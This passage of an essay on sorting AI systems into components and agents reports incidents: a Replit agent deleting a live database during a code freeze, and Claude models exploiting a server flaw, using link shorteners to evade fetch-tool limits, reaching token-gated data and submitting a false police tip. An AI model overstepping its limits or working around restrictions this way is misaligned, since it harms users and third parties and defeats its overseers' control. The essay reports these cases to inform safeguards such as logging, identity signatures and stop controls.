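Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

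Replit already sold this system as an agent, which was the right label, but the label didn't come with a restricted account or a separate test database. A company's risk team might have insisted on both before approving an agent, but Lemkin was using a product designed for people without a risk team. For these users, the vendor's defaults matter far more than any classification.

Separating test data from live data is an old rule that also protects companies from human programmers, and Replit could have applied it without deciding whether its product was an agent. But it did matter that the product worked as an agent, because a component would only have suggested code, and Lemkin would have had to run the destructive command personally. Lemkin might still have done that, but not right after declaring a freeze.

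### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. The right-hand column lists what a reviewer might have assumed about each system beforehand.

| What Claude did | What a reviewer might have assumed |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | It can't run commands there |
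| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have | It fills in the form and stops |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | It only reads data that is open to it |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | It stays within the tool's limits |

Most of these behaviours are forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, notes that the cases Anthropic describes in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, where nobody had asked Claude to attack anything.

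A classification can also fail when a model gains a new tool during a task, as Claude in effect did when it found a flaw that let it run commands on a server. No employee had added a connector or changed a setting, so a nightly comparison with the inventory would have found nothing wrong. A list of tools describes what a system can do only if the restrictions on those tools hold when the model tries to get around them. Testers therefore need to include tasks that the system can't complete within its limits, to see whether it stops.

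The false police tip is the case with the most public detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

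The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. Fortune quotes a police statement that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

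Claude's task was to make up something to do on a page that nobody had chosen, and then to do it. That would be harmless on most pages, but this page's main function was to collect tips about murders, so the obvious example task was to submit a tip. Persistence doesn't explain this case very well, because Claude seems to have met no obstacles.

Claude was working as an agent here, since it chose its own steps and carried them out on a live website. The company's account groups the cases under evaluations and internal use, so whoever set up the run probably thought of it as testing rather than deployment. Treating it as testing may have mattered more than whether Claude was classed as an agent or a component. Many frameworks call for the strictest review before a system reaches customers, and this one had no customers, although it could still contact the police.

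If Anthropic had classified the run as a live deployment, someone might have asked which websites the system could change and blocked it from submitting forms. Calling the system an agent might have made no difference, because the people running it presumably already knew it was one.

Anthropic's response also focused on access. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). PyTorchKR's summary adds that access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. According to the same summary, it thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it doesn't rely on clearer instructions alone, because users give models ambiguous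 tasks every day.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents. The false tip fits that description, since a spam filter caught it. Outsiders can't check most of the others, because the company withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Would two assessors draw the same line?

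A classification isn't much use if it depends on who makes it. There doesn't seem to be a published study in which several assessors independently sorted the same deployed systems into components and agents.

The closest evidence is narrower. Reviewers of the AI Agent Index found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%). But each expert filled in certain kinds of field for every product, and at least one other person then reviewed the entries. Reviewers who can see the first answer are more likely to agree with it, and many fields hold simple facts such as a price or release date. Cihon and colleagues had three raters assess the same applications, but these were all code built on one framework, and the raters scored features of autonomy without deciding which applications were agents.

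A proper study would have to do more than count matching answers. Suppose a company has 100 systems, and two assessors each label 10 of them as agents at random. They would still agree on about 82 systems, because most of the time both would say "component". If two real assessors with the same proportions agreed on 90, their agreement beyond chance would be:

(90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44

Complete agreement would score 1, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90% sounds. The study should also ask each assessor which controls the system needs. Two people might disagree about whether System D is an agent but both want a limit on its payments, and then their disagreement would not harm the shop. It would be more worrying if both called System E an agent but only one wanted to test whole cases.

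### Why the distinction may still be worth making

Given these problems, the shop could drop the distinction and instead ask what each system can access and what damage it could do. That would have helped with Replit's agent and the police tip, but it would leave out something the shop needs after an accident.

Suppose System D wrongly pays $60. An investigator who has the customer's email, the model's label and the code can work out what happened, because the code allows only one response to each label. If System E makes the same mistake, the code shows only that the model could have called any of its tools in any order. Without a log of what the model read and did, the investigator can't tell whether it saw an outdated record, followed instructions in a hostile email or misread the policy. The shop needs to know which of its systems choose their own steps so that it can keep these logs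 before something goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents only because it had kept them.

Identities are useful for similar reasons. When System D's payment code acts, the bank sees a program that always does the same thing. An agent may contact organisations that its owner never thought of, and they need a way to find out whose agent it is. Of the 30 products in the index, only ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, so the site can verify where the request came from. If Claude's tip had carried such a signature, and the police website had checked for it, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July.

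An owner also needs to be able to stop the agent. Four of the 30 products run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all their agents at once. If System E starts paying the wrong people, its owner should be able to stop it without also shutting down the agent that answers delivery questions. The shop can only arrange this in advance if it knows that System E is an agent and who is responsible for it.

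Assessors can do all this without agreeing about every borderline system. A manager could ask each team which of its systems let a model choose the next step, and most teams could answer for most systems in a few minutes. That question will miss System D, so the manager also needs to ask which systems can move money or change records without a person's approval. The answers will go out of date, so it is worth asking again when tools, permissions or connections change, not just once a year.
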